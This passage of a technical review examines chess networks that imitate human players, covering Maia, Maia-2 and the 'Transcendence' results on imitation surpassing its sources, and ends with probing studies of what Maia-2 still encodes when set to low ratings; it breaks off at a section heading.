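Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, used human moves to estimate how much search best describes the players. They assumed that all players want to win but differ in how much they calculate. In their model, a player draws a number of playouts before each move from a distribution shared by that player's group, then chooses a move as MCTS would after that many playouts. Fitting the model means finding the distribution that makes the group's actual moves most probable. This takes little computation because a search of 100 playouts includes every shorter search.

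They trained a small network on about 6 million moves and fitted the distributions on a separate set of about 75,000. Without search, the network matched 42.1% of players' moves. A fixed 100 playouts raised this to 43.6%, and fitting the number of playouts to players grouped by rating raised it to 44.2%. Fitting the exploration constant to each group instead gave 43.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding search, and fitting the number of playouts to each group added another 0.6 percentage points.

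The accuracies are far below Maia's, probably because the network was smaller and was trained on much less data. Search also has more mistakes to correct when the network is weak, so a better network probably wouldn't gain the same 2 points.

The estimated number of playouts rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. The link with the opponent's rating might mean that people think harder against strong opponents, or it might arise because chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so the opponent's rating reflects the player's own. A larger estimate means that a person's moves look more like those of a longer search with this particular network. That could just mean that the moves are better, so it does not show that the person examined more positions.

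### What a single pass leaves out

The result also implies that one pass through Maia's network misses some consequences that influence human moves. Jacob and colleagues' search had no chess knowledge beyond Maia's own policy and value and the rules that determine which positions can follow. If one pass had already accounted for everything Maia could recognize in those later positions, evaluating them separately could not have improved the prediction, but it did, by more than a point for players rated 1900.

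This may be due more to Maia's small size than to imitation. A larger network could learn to account for more of those consequences in one pass, leaving less for search to add. Allie, a much larger network, improved by only 0.2 percentage points, from 55.7% to 55.9%, when Zhang and colleagues added their own form of search. However, Allie differs from Maia in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of size.

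## Can a network play better than the players it copies?

Three of the nine Maias have had accounts on Lichess since February 2020, so their strength is on public record. The bots maia1, maia5 and maia9 use the networks trained on players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s. Each bot plays its network's most probable move, without search.

| Bot | Players it copies | Blitz, December 2021 | Blitz, mid-2024 | Rapid, mid-2024 |
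|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1458 | 1432 | 1513 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1654 | 1498 | 1662 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1774 | 1644 | 1782 |

The 2021 ratings come from a list in Kaufman and Sherwany's forum thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (2021), and the later ones from the bots' profiles.

The weakest bot has a higher Lichess rating than any player it copied. Its blitz rating was 233 points above the top of its training band in 2024, and had reached 1487 when Klein played it a few years earlier. The strongest bot, maia9, is weaker than the players it copied, with 2024 Lichess ratings 256 points below the bottom of its band in blitz and 118 points below in rapid. By April 2026 its blitz rating had recovered only to 1686. The middle bot has stayed near its band, just below it in blitz in 2024 and somewhat above it in rapid.

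The players that maia1 and maia9 were trained to imitate are in rating bands 800 points apart. Under the Elo formula, a player with a lead of that size is expected to score 99%. The two bots' blitz ratings in 2024 were only 212 points apart, which gives the higher-rated bot an expected score of 77%.

In 2024 maia1's bullet rating on Lichess was 1588, 156 points above its blitz rating, and maia5's bullet rating was also at least 156 points above its blitz rating. Time pressure could explain these gaps if it makes people play worse but doesn't affect the bots. It wouldn't explain why maia1's ratings in rapid (1513) and in still slower games (1582) were also above its blitz rating. Lichess rates each speed separately, so a difference between two speeds may reflect who plays at each speed as much as how well the bot plays.

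Bot ratings have other problems. Sherwany, who wrote a chess program that plays on Lichess, argues that bots there are badly underrated because copies of Stockfish keep beating them. The Maias are also predictable. When they launched, one user complained in a Lichess forum thread of getting almost the same game every time, and an opponent who has found a winning line can repeat it. Both effects lower a bot's rating, so they can't explain why maia1 is so strong, but they may account for part of maia9's shortfall. Between 2021 and 2024 maia5 lost 156 points and maia9 lost 130, presumably with no change to their networks, so the ratings are accurate only to within perhaps 150 points.

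### Mistakes that cancel out

Anderson and colleagues' committee comparison would explain maia1's strength. If the best move in a position has a probability of 50% and five mistakes have 10% each, a program that samples from these probabilities makes a mistake half the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 83% of the time, and near 0 it always does. This works even if no player is better than the others and each finds the best move only half the time, because the best move is still the most popular one.

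Lowering the temperature favors the best move only if players' mistakes are spread across different moves. Suppose instead that 50% of players fall into the same trap, 40% find the best move and 10% make some other mistake. At a temperature of 0.5, the network falls into the trap 60% of the time and plays the best move 38% of the time. Near 0, it falls into the trap every time. This could still improve its play if the rarer mistake is much worse, because a low temperature removes that mistake. If the trap loses a pawn and the rarer mistake loses a queen (worth about nine pawns), always falling into the trap loses less on average than playing each move as often as the players do.

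Players at a given level make both predictable and random mistakes, and averaging removes mainly the random ones. CSSLab proposes using Maia to tell people which kind each of their blunders was. In the Maia team's test, about a quarter of the worst blunders were the network's own first choice, so a low temperature makes the network certain to play them. In the other three-quarters, the network ranked another move higher, and that move was presumably often better.

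A network can also make mistakes that the players it copies wouldn't. In Klein's game, maia1 let both of White's rooks reach its second rank and then captured a pawn instead of stopping a simple threat of checkmate. Klein thinks most amateurs would have seen the threat, and he blames the network's lack of calculation. A bot's strength therefore depends on how good the players' most popular moves are and how well the network predicts them.

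### When can imitation beat every source?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues give the averaging argument a mathematical form. They suppose that k players supply the data. Player i is a function fᵢ that assigns a probability to every move in every position, and each move in each position earns a fixed reward. The quality of a player, R(fᵢ), is the average reward over a set of test positions when the player draws moves from those probabilities. A network f transcends its sources if

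R(f) > max R(fᵢ)

so it must beat the best of the players and not merely the average one.

Their Proposition 1 is the limit on sampling at temperature 1 introduced earlier. Under its assumptions the ideal network is the average of the players, and the expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

R(f) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

because an average can't exceed its largest term.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that moves earn rewards one at a time. Suppose a game has two critical moments, and a player must get both right to win. One player always gets the first right and the second wrong, and another does the reverse, so neither ever wins. A network that gives each player's choice a probability of 50% at both moments will get both right in a quarter of its games. At temperature 1, it does better than both players, although its average reward per move is the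 same as theirs. The example still assumes that both players supply moves in every position. In real games, only the first player would reach the second moment with a good position, so the network would learn that player's mistake there.

Proposition 2 states that a network beats all its sources at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing its most probable move beats them. The proof just takes the limit as the temperature goes to 0. Whether a low temperature helps therefore depends on whether the most popular moves are good enough, which the proposition doesn't establish.

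The paper's formula for temperature is wrong, or at least differs from normal practice. It divides each probability by the temperature and takes the exponential, whereas programs divide the logarithm of the probability. At temperature 1, the paper's formula would flatten the predictions considerably, yet the experiments use 1 as the setting that leaves them unchanged. The proof still holds, because both formulas lead to the most probable move as the temperature approaches 0.

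The other two propositions describe cases in which the most probable move is always best. In Proposition 3, a single player chooses a legal move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays perfectly. With 30 legal moves, one best move and ρ = 0.9, the player chooses the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A network that always chooses this player's most probable move therefore plays perfectly, even though the player is very weak.

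Proposition 4 covers several specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in one type of position and at random in all others. The test includes at least two of these types. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the best move again gets 13% of the vote and every other move gets 3%. Nine of the ten players choose at random, but their votes are spread evenly over all 30 moves, so the specialist's choice still comes out ahead.

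Both results depend on the wrong moves being spread evenly. If two of the nine ignorant specialists always make the same mistake, they outvote the one expert, and the mistake gets a probability of 22% while the best move gets 12%. Maia can predict many blunders, so chess players clearly share misconceptions, and the propositions alone can't show whether averaging helps in real games.

### Transformers trained below a ceiling

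Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million weights on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The full database for those months has about a billion games. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The researchers call the networks ChessFormers, but they are unrelated to the Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3.

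The networks read each game as text in standard chess notation and learn to predict the next character from a set of 32. They get no board positions, ratings or rules. In play, a network writes its next move as text and loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts.

Each network played 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always writes its most probable character, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. (Elsewhere the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the network capped at 1000.) The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. At temperature 1, none of the networks beat its cap, which is what Proposition 1 would suggest.

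Choosing the most probable character can produce a different move than a vote among players would. Suppose 45% of players advance the king's pawn, a move whose notation starts with e, while 30% move one knight and 25% the other, both written with an initial N. The pawn move is the most popular, but N is the most probable first character, so the network would move a knight. This probably makes the networks somewhat weaker, since they sometimes fail to play the most popular move even when they have learned it.

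Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement comes from. They took 100 games that the network capped at 1000 had played against the weakest Stockfish level at a temperature of 0.001. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Agrees with Stockfish's best move | Among Stockfish's top five |
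|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature added about 2 percentage points to the average chance of winning after a move. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 points in some. In one of the paper's examples, Black's rook shields the queen from attack, and only one rook move avoids heavy losses. As the temperature falls, the network increasingly chooses that move. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which a low temperature filters out. Each side makes about 38 moves per game, so removing a few blunders can make a large difference.

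Zhang and colleagues are careful to claim only that their networks make fewer mistakes than the players they copied. The paper offers no evidence that a low temperature produces ideas those players couldn't have had.

### How reliable are the ratings?

Zhang and colleagues rated the networks indirectly. They first had three Stockfish levels play several hundred games against maia1, maia5 and maia9, which gave the Stockfish levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of about 45 to 59 points. They then rated the networks from their results against Stockfish, so the networks never played the people they were supposed to surpass.

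The opponents were also rather strong. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 36 points in 100 games against the first Stockfish level, 9 against the second and 2 against the third. Most of the information about a network at this level therefore comes from the 100 games against the first Stockfish level. In another 100 games against it, the network's score could easily differ by 5 points, which would move its rating by nearly 40.

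The chain also depends on strength carrying over from one kind of opponent to another. A network that copies people may do better or worse against a weakened engine than a person with the same rating would. The Maias at the start of the chain themselves had unstable ratings.

Even so, the main result for the network capped at 1000 looks safe. A person rated 1000 should score about 4 points in 100 games against the first Stockfish level, compared with 36 for a player rated 1450. No plausible error in the method would close that gap. The advantage of roughly 200 points for the network capped at 1300 is less secure, and an error of 100 points could mean that the third network slightly passed 1500 rather than failing to pass it. The Maia bots support the pattern, since maia1's rating, based on tens of thousands of games, exceeds that of the players it copies by a similar margin.

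### Why did the third network not pass its ceiling?

Zhang and colleagues think its training data wasn't diverse enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, averaging would remove fewer mistakes as players improve.

They tested this by measuring how much players disagree. They sampled a million games from each set of data and kept the positions with more than 100 human moves, about 3,000 per set. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the players' choices and divided it by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. The average was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for those up to 1300 and lowest for those up to 1500, as the explanation requires.

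The measure has two weaknesses. Positions that occur so often are nearly all from the opening, the early middlegame or the endgame, so the measure misses the positions in which many games are decided. It also doesn't depend on which moves are good. In the first example above, with one move at 50% and five at 10%, the entropy would be the same if the popular move were the blunder and one of the others were best. A low temperature would then make the network play the blunder almost every time. Players may also disagree because two openings are equally good. When entropy is high, averaging may therefore help, hurt or make no difference.

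The experiment doesn't exclude another explanation. The three networks had the same size and design, and all of them ended up near 1500. That may be about as well as a network of this kind plays when it has to follow the game from text and choose a move without search. The network capped at 1500 also learned from all the players below its cap, so the average player it copied was well below 1500. It probably did benefit from averaging, even though it didn't beat the best players it copied.

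The Maias take the board position as input and have a different design, but their ratings are also close together. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, by the Lichess blogger jk_182, suggests that the networks themselves are part of the reason. It tested Maia 1100, Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 on 20,552 puzzles, in which the player has to find a sequence of winning moves. People on Lichess had attempted each puzzle at least 20,000 times, so its difficulty rating should be reliable. The networks' performance ratings were 1336, 1362 and 1363 for complete solutions, and 1411, 1434 and 1435 when a correct first move was enough.

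Puzzle ratings are on their own scale, so these figures don't compare directly with the bots' ratings in games. But people rated 1900 are surely much better at tactics than people rated 1100, and the networks that copy them are almost equal. Maia 1900 seems to have learned its players' preferences in ordinary positions without learning to find the moves they find in sharp ones. Stronger players find those moves by calculation, and a small network without search may be unable to reproduce the results. The large gain in strength that Maia 1900 gets from search is consistent with this explanation.

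If a lack of diversity held back the third network, a larger one trained on the same games should also stop near 1500, but it should do better if the network's own limits were responsible. Measuring the same networks' strength at several sizes and caps would distinguish these explanations and show how much of maia9's weakness is due to its players and how much to the network.

### Other ways to beat the sources

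*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to players, or writers, who make the same mistakes. Its experiments use invented facts about fictional people and places, so the researchers know exactly what each simulated expert believes. Majority voting worked very well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a language model trained on their statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

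When many experts share a misconception, voting fails, but a network can still gain if people supply more data on the subjects they know best. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. It drops the assumption in Proposition 1 that everyone is equally likely to supply the answer, so it can work even at temperature 1. For two experts a and b, they show that the network can beat both only if

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

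where rₐ and r_b are the experts' expected rewards on a question and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the data on it. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who supplies more of the answers. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success.

A network can outperform the players it copies if each player supplies more of the training moves in the positions they play well. Chess players may do this to some extent, because they choose their openings. Suppose one player scores 0.7 per move in the Sicilian Defense and 0.4 in the French Defense, and another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both openings, each player averages 0.55. If each supplies half the training moves in both openings, a network that samples from its predictions also averages 0.55. If each instead supplies 80% of the training moves in their stronger opening, the network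 averages 0.64, which is higher than either player. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect in real games, though researchers could compare players' results in their usual openings with their results in other openings.

In Abreu and colleagues' last case, skill generalization, no single expert can answer the questions. They trained a language model on facts known to different experts, then asked it questions that required combining two of those facts. The model answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule answered 20% correctly.

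The chess networks also have to generalize, because most positions after the opening occur only once and there is no vote on what to play in them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and the game. In response, they plot the internal states of one of their networks and show that positions with similar prospects tend to lie close together. A network can thus pool what different players did in similar positions, but whether this amounts to a fair vote depends on which positions it treats as similar. If it groups a position in which a sacrifice wins with many others in which the same sacrifice loses, the majority choice will be wrong for the winning position.

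### Networks that copy one player

Models of individual players can test the averaging explanation, because they don't combine different players' mistakes, which could cancel out. Proposition 3 implies that a network could still outplay the one person it copies if that person's mistakes were random. But the network will learn any habitual mistakes and still make them at a low temperature.

Many of a player's mistakes are habits. The personal versions of Maia described earlier, from McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues' *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), predicted both players' good moves and their serious blunders better than the ordinary Maia did. With 100 games instead of ten, the researchers correctly identified a player from a pool of 400 98% of the time. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone.

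If mistakes can identify the person who made them, they differ from one player to the next, which helps to explain why averaging across many players works. A network trained on everyone gives each of these mistakes a low probability, while a network trained on one person gives that person's mistakes a high probability. If averaging is the explanation, a low temperature should give a personal network less of an advantage over its player than it gives maia1 over players rated 1100.

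Research on networks that copy individual players has mostly measured how accurately they predict a player's moves, which doesn't show whether they play better than that player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues started every personal network from Maia 1900, which was trained on many people's games, after finding that the choice of Maia made little difference and that starting from random weights was much worse. A personal network might therefore play better than its player because of what it learned from other people.

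The fewer games a player provides, the more a network adapted to that player relies on what it learned from others. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that the older method of continued training needs about 5,000 games to improve on the ordinary Maia, and that with 1,000 games it makes the predictions worse. The paper's own method, Maia4All, improves them with at most 2,500 games per player. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) starts with Maia-2 at its setting for players rated over 2000, and reports that adapting it to individual players raises accuracy by only 0.5% on average. The gain may be small because strong players have fewer personal habits to learn, but a better starting network or a shortage of games could also explain it.

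A fair test would train a personal network for each of a set of players with tens of thousands of games, then have that network and a Maia for the player's rating band play the same opponents at temperatures of 1 and near 0. If training on many players matters as much as the theory implies, lowering the temperature should help the Maia more than the personal network. The test would work best with players rated around 1100, because they make the most mistakes and maia1's results show how much stronger than such players a network can become.

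## Maia-2 as one network for all ratings

The nine Maias predict well individually, but together they don't give a consistent account of how players improve. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle rated 1500 in which one move gives checkmate. Maia 1100 predicts the mating move, but Maia 1700, which was trained on the games of much better players, does not. If a teaching program used these networks to show students what players at each level would do, it could present the right move at one level, a blunder at the next and the right move again above that.

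The agreement figures from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that such reversals are common. From Maia 1100 to Maia 1900, the predicted move changes in 21, 21, 22 and 23% of positions at successive 200-point steps, or 0.87 times per position on average. If the prediction never changed more than once in any position, Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 would disagree in 87% of positions. They disagree in 35%, so the prediction must change repeatedly in many positions, and presumably it often returns to an earlier move. Some of this is probably chance, because when two moves are almost equally popular, small differences between separately trained networks can determine which one each network predicts.

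The Maias also ignore the opponent's rating, although people may play differently against someone much stronger or weaker.

### How the ratings enter the network

Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts them into 11 categories: below 1100, nine 100-point bands, and 2000 and above. (A formula in the paper implies 12, but its data tables list 11.) Each category has a vector of 128 numbers, which training adjusts along with the other weights. For every position, the network looks up one vector for the player to move and one for the opponent.

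Tang and colleagues represented ratings as categories rather than as a plain number because people's play doesn't change in proportion to their rating. The vectors have no built-in order, so the network has to learn from the games that players in the 1300s resemble those in the 1200s and 1400s. The network makes the same predictions for players rated 2050 and 2700 because the top category gives them the same vector.

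Maia-2 processes the position with a convolutional encoder much like Maia's but larger, with 12 residual blocks of 256 planes. The input is 18 planes that mark the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and any square where a pawn can capture en passant. The output is eight planes, each describing a learned feature across the whole board.

Unlike Maia, Maia-2 receives no earlier positions, which reduces the compute needed for training and lets the network handle puzzles, which have no history. Tang and colleagues argue that the current position contains everything a player needs to choose a good move, and that earlier moves have little effect on human choices. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) suggests that the effect is larger. It kept Maia-2's categories and method of using them, and found that adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a version with only the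 position. By comparison, adding seven earlier positions to a small Maia-3 raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

The next stage is a transformer, which works on a list of vectors called tokens. Maia-2 turns each of the eight planes into one token by converting its 64 numbers into a vector of 1,024. Monroe and colleagues criticize this choice because transformers for text and images normally divide their input by location, so each token stands for a word or an image patch.

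Transformers combine tokens through a step called attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each token's value goes into the result. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

Q* = Q + (eₐ ⊕ eₒ)W*

Q contains the queries computed from the position, and eₐ and eₒ are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent. The symbol ⊕ joins the two vectors end to end, and W* is a learned matrix that converts the result to the size of a query.

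If s is the added term, the score for query q and key k changes from q·k to q·k + s·k. Because s·k depends on both the ratings and the token that supplies the key, it raises or lowers that token's influence. For example, if there are only two tokens and their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 50%. If the ratings raise one of the final scores by 1, that token's weight rises to 73%. A different rating can therefore make the network rely more on one feature of the board and less on another.

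The ratings enter both of the network's attention blocks. The network then averages the eight tokens into one vector and computes its outputs from that vector. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) points out that the layer that turns this vector into move probabilities is the same for every rating and receives no separate rating input.

Besides the policy and the value, Maia-2 has an auxiliary output that predicts which moves are legal, which piece the human moved, where it started and landed, what it captured and whether it gave check. This output is meant to give the network more to learn from each position than just which move was played.

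### Training on uneven games

The original Maias had mixed ratings for different game speeds, so Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 only on rapid games. They also wanted games between players of very different strength, which are rare. They went through the Lichess database in chunks of 20,000 games and took at most 20 games from each chunk for each pairing of rating categories. Common pairings reached this limit quickly, so rare ones made up a larger share of the training data.

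This left 169 million games, with 9.1 billion positions, out of more than 5 billion scanned. According to the paper's counts, about 31% of the selected games are between players in the same category, 28% between players in neighboring categories, and 42% between players at least two categories apart. Even the most extreme pairing, a player below 1100 against one rated 2000 or more, has about 228,000 games.

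The paper gives the range of the training data as January 2013 to November 2023, excluding December 2019, which was reserved for testing. Tang and colleagues' code repository instead gives May 2018 as the start for the released networks, which have separate rapid and blitz versions.

### How much more accurate is it?

Tang and colleagues tested Maia-2 on the same groups of players as the earlier Maias. To separate the effect of the design from the effect of the extra data, they also trained a version only on games available to Maia. The table gives the percentage of moves matched. The second row shows the highest percentage among Maia 1100, Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 for each group.

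| Network | Up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1500 | 50.79 | 52.61 | 50.76 | 51.39 |
| Best Maia for each group | 51.48 | 52.61 | 53.20 | 52.43 |
| Maia-2, Maia's data only | 51.51 | 53.54 | 53.16 | 52.74 |
| Maia-2 | 51.72 | 54.15 | 53.87 | 53.25 |

When Maia-2 is compared with the best Maia for each rating group, its overall lead in accuracy is 0.8 points, most of it from the middle group. The paper emphasizes the lead of almost 2 points over Maia 1500, the best single Maia on average, but there is little reason to use Maia 1500 for every player when there are nine Maias to choose from. The group over 2000 has only 8,181 test positions, so each accuracy there has a standard error of about half a point, and Maia-2's 0.7-point lead in that group could be due to chance.

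The share of the improvement credited to the design also depends on which Maia is used for comparison. Tang and colleagues attribute 73% to the design and 27% to the additional data, because the version trained on Maia's data gains 1.35 of the 1.86 points over Maia 1500. Compared with the best Maia for each group, that version gains only 0.31 of 0.82 points, or 38%. Even this 38% isn't due only to the design, since the single network could also learn from games between unevenly rated players, which the separate Maias had to leave out.

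Size may have helped too, since Maia-2's 23.3 million weights are about three times as many as the nine released Maias have together.

A later test on blitz games gave similar results. Monroe and colleagues report 52.0% accuracy for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the Maias when each position is given to the Maia closest to the player's rating. (Maia-3 reached 57.1%.) Separate networks can also be more accurate than Maia-2. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) trained small transformers for each 100-point rating band, and they outperformed Maia-2 in every band on blitz games. These transformers also use recent moves and the clock, so their advantage may not come from training separate networks.

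Maia-2's advantage is clearer in the probabilities it gives to human moves. Perplexity, the usual summary of these probabilities, is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss and is lower for better predictions. It was 4.67 for Maia 1900, the best of the three Maias tested, and 4.07 for Maia-2. This means the geometric mean probability given to the move the human played rose from 21.4% to 24.6%. The improvement in perplexity was small for players rated up to 1600, from 4.44 to 4.30, and much larger for the two stronger groups. The figure of 4.67 may be a little high, since Jacob and colleagues measured a loss for Maia 1900 on different positions that corresponds to a perplexity of 4.22.

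Tang and colleagues also tested the version trained on Maia's data with parts of its design removed. Average accuracy fell from 52.74% to 52.09% without the auxiliary output, and to 51.75% without the attention blocks. In the test without attention blocks, they attached the rating vectors directly to the encoded position just before the outputs. If the output layer was linear, as it is in Maia-2, a rating could only make a given move more or less likely by the same amount in every position. For example, a higher rating could not make capturing a pawn more likely when the capture is safe and less likely when it is a trap. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point with this limited use of ratings, which suggests that most of the network's accuracy comes from what players of all levels have in common.

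### Does it improve steadily?

Tang and colleagues measured consistency by tracking the probability each model gave the best move as the rating increased, using positions with recorded Stockfish evaluations. The probability rose at every step in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in only 1% for the nine Maias. That 1% is far above chance, since nine unrelated numbers would be in ascending order once in 362,880 cases, but it is of little use to a teacher. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises steadily from 22% at 1100 to 45% at 1900, and the mate is its first choice from 1500 on.

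A second test uses only the top move. It counts the positions in which a network predicts a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. Maia-2 does this in about 23% of positions and the Maias in 17%, a smaller difference than in the first test. For players over 2000, the figures are nearly equal, at 21.7% and 20.5%. Much of the improvement in consistency is therefore in the probabilities, so a program that shows students only the top move would benefit less.

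Using one set of weights for all ratings encourages consistency because only the rating vectors change between two predictions for the same position. Players in neighboring rating categories have similar habits, so training tends to give their vectors similar effects. Networks trained separately for each rating also differ because of chance variation in training. Maia-2's way of adding ratings to queries may not be essential. Siu and Istead (2026) found in *UniMaia* that predictions also varied continuously with rating in a network that receives the rating in a written prompt.

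Changing the player's rating changes Maia-2's top move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changes it in up to 6%. The separate networks Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predict different moves in 35% of positions. That figure comes from a different set of test positions, but the gap suggests that a good part of the difference between the separate Maias is unrelated to skill.

A more consistent network is not necessarily more accurate, however. Real players may get worse at some positions before they get better, for example when they have just learned an attacking idea and try it where it doesn't work. A network that left out this temporary decline would score better on the first test but describe players less accurately. Researchers could check this by comparing Maia-2's probabilities with how often players at each level chose the best move, using opening positions that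 thousands of players at every level have reached.

### What the shared weights imply

Maia-2's encoder receives no ratings, so it produces the same description of a position whether the network is imitating a beginner or an expert. All differences between the two arise later, in the attention blocks. The encoder therefore has to support predictions for players of every rating. By contrast, the original Maia 1100 learned only from players rated in the 1100s and may never have developed the features needed to predict better players.

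Tang and colleagues looked for these features with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a fact about the position from the network's internal numbers. They compared the numbers just before and just after the attention blocks. After attention, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation better at high ratings than at low ones. They predicted simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, about equally well at every rating. They also predicted the evaluation less well after attention than before it, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for human imperfection.

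Maia-2 may therefore play weakly even when the network contains the relevant knowledge. The encoder may represent a threat that the later stages then underweight in order to predict a beginner's move. The shared encoder doesn't prove this, because the attention blocks could also discard the information at low ratings. But Jiao and colleagues used more detailed probes and found that 172 simple chess concepts remain almost equally readable at all ratings. In the checkmate puzzle, at least, the network uses the same weights when it misses the mate at 1100 as when it finds it at 1900.

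## What Maia-2 still represents when told to play weakly

Maia-2's weaker play at low ratings could arise in two ways. Suppose Black attacks a white knight twice and White defends it only once. Maia-2 might leave the knight to be captured when the rating is set below 1100, but move it away when the rating is set to 1900. Under one explanation, which Jiao and colleagues call skill-dependent knowledge encoding, the network's activations contain less information about the threat at the low setting. Under the other, skill-dependent knowledge externalization, the activations contain the information at both settings, but it influences the move differently.

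"Knowledge" here means facts about the current position that a probe can read from the network's internal state, whether or not those facts affect the move.

### Blunders that disappear at higher ratings

To compare the explanations, Jiao and colleagues needed positions in which the rating clearly makes a difference. They ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions with recorded Stockfish evaluations, at each of its 11 rating categories, always giving both players the same rating. They kept a position if Maia-2's top move was wrong at the lowest setting, switched to Stockfish's best move at some higher setting and remained the same at all settings above that. Of the roughly 2.28 million positions that passed, they kept only the 1,147,280 in which Maia-2's move at the lowest setting was a blunder by the Maia team's definition. They reserved a fifth of these for testing.

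In this collection Maia-2 is therefore always wrong at its lowest setting and always right at its highest. Perhaps one position in nine would qualify, since only about 23% of positions in Tang and colleagues' sample showed a lasting switch to the best move, and about half of Jiao and colleagues' candidates passed the blunder test.

### Reading 172 concepts

Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern single squares, with two for each of the 64 squares. One is true if the player to move has a piece there with more attackers than defenders. The other is true if the opponent has such a piece there. The remaining 44 concepts include exposed kings, possible queen captures, forks, pins, bishop pairs and control of open files. A short program can check each of them from the board alone, without looking ahead. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one applicable concept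 that the low-rating move did not.

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a chess position contained a given concept. After each of Maia-2's two attention blocks, they averaged the network's tokens into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and each probe made its prediction from a weighted sum of those numbers. Half the positions for each concept contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and rating, 3,784 in all.

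Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Each concept's accuracy varied little across the 11 ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Some of this spread is probably noise, since each test set had at most 2,000 positions, and an accuracy of 96% on 2,000 positions has a standard error of about 0.44 points.

Training a separate probe for each rating could hide a change, however, because a new probe would adapt if the network stored the same facts in a different form at low ratings. Jiao and colleagues therefore applied each probe, without retraining, to the network's internal states at the other ratings. Accuracy averaged 95.6% after the first block and 95.4% after the second. Probes trained at the highest rating were still 93.2% and 92.8% accurate, respectively, on states from the lowest. The rating changes the internal state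 slightly, but the concepts can still be decoded in nearly the same way.

Maia-2's design makes this result likely. Its encoder describes the board without using the players' ratings, and each attention block adds its output to that description instead of replacing it, so facts in the description should survive unless the blocks remove or obscure them. Jiao and colleagues also do not report how well their probes work on an untrained network. That comparison would show how much of the 96% comes from simple information about the board that any network passes along.

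The result may not extend to judgments that take more than counting attackers and defenders, and the encoding explanation could still be right for those. In the earlier probes by Tang and colleagues, Stockfish's overall evaluation, which is not among the 172 concepts, became easier to decode at higher ratings. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports the same trend for many concepts in networks trained to emulate players of different levels. If those networks were trained separately, like the original Maias, they may have learned different features.

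### Encoded is not the same as used

A probe can detect information in a network that has no effect on the network's decisions. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in the board game Hex by pairing probes with behavioral tests. They built positions that an AlphaZero-style program could win only by acting on a particular concept, then checked whether it did.

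Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, compared how well probes read a concept with how much that concept matters to play. They retrained Stockfish's evaluation network without any positions in which only one side has a pair of bishops, then tested it in 9,000 games against the normal version. It was 21.7 Elo points weaker. A network retrained without the equivalent positions for a pair of knights was only 10.0 points weaker, yet probes read the two concepts from the normal network almost equally well. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance.

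Jiao and colleagues' probes are therefore evidence that Maia-2 doesn't lose these 172 facts at low ratings, but they can't show that the facts influence its moves. The paper's two interventions test for that influence by changing part of the network and observing which moves it then predicts.

### Retraining the output layer

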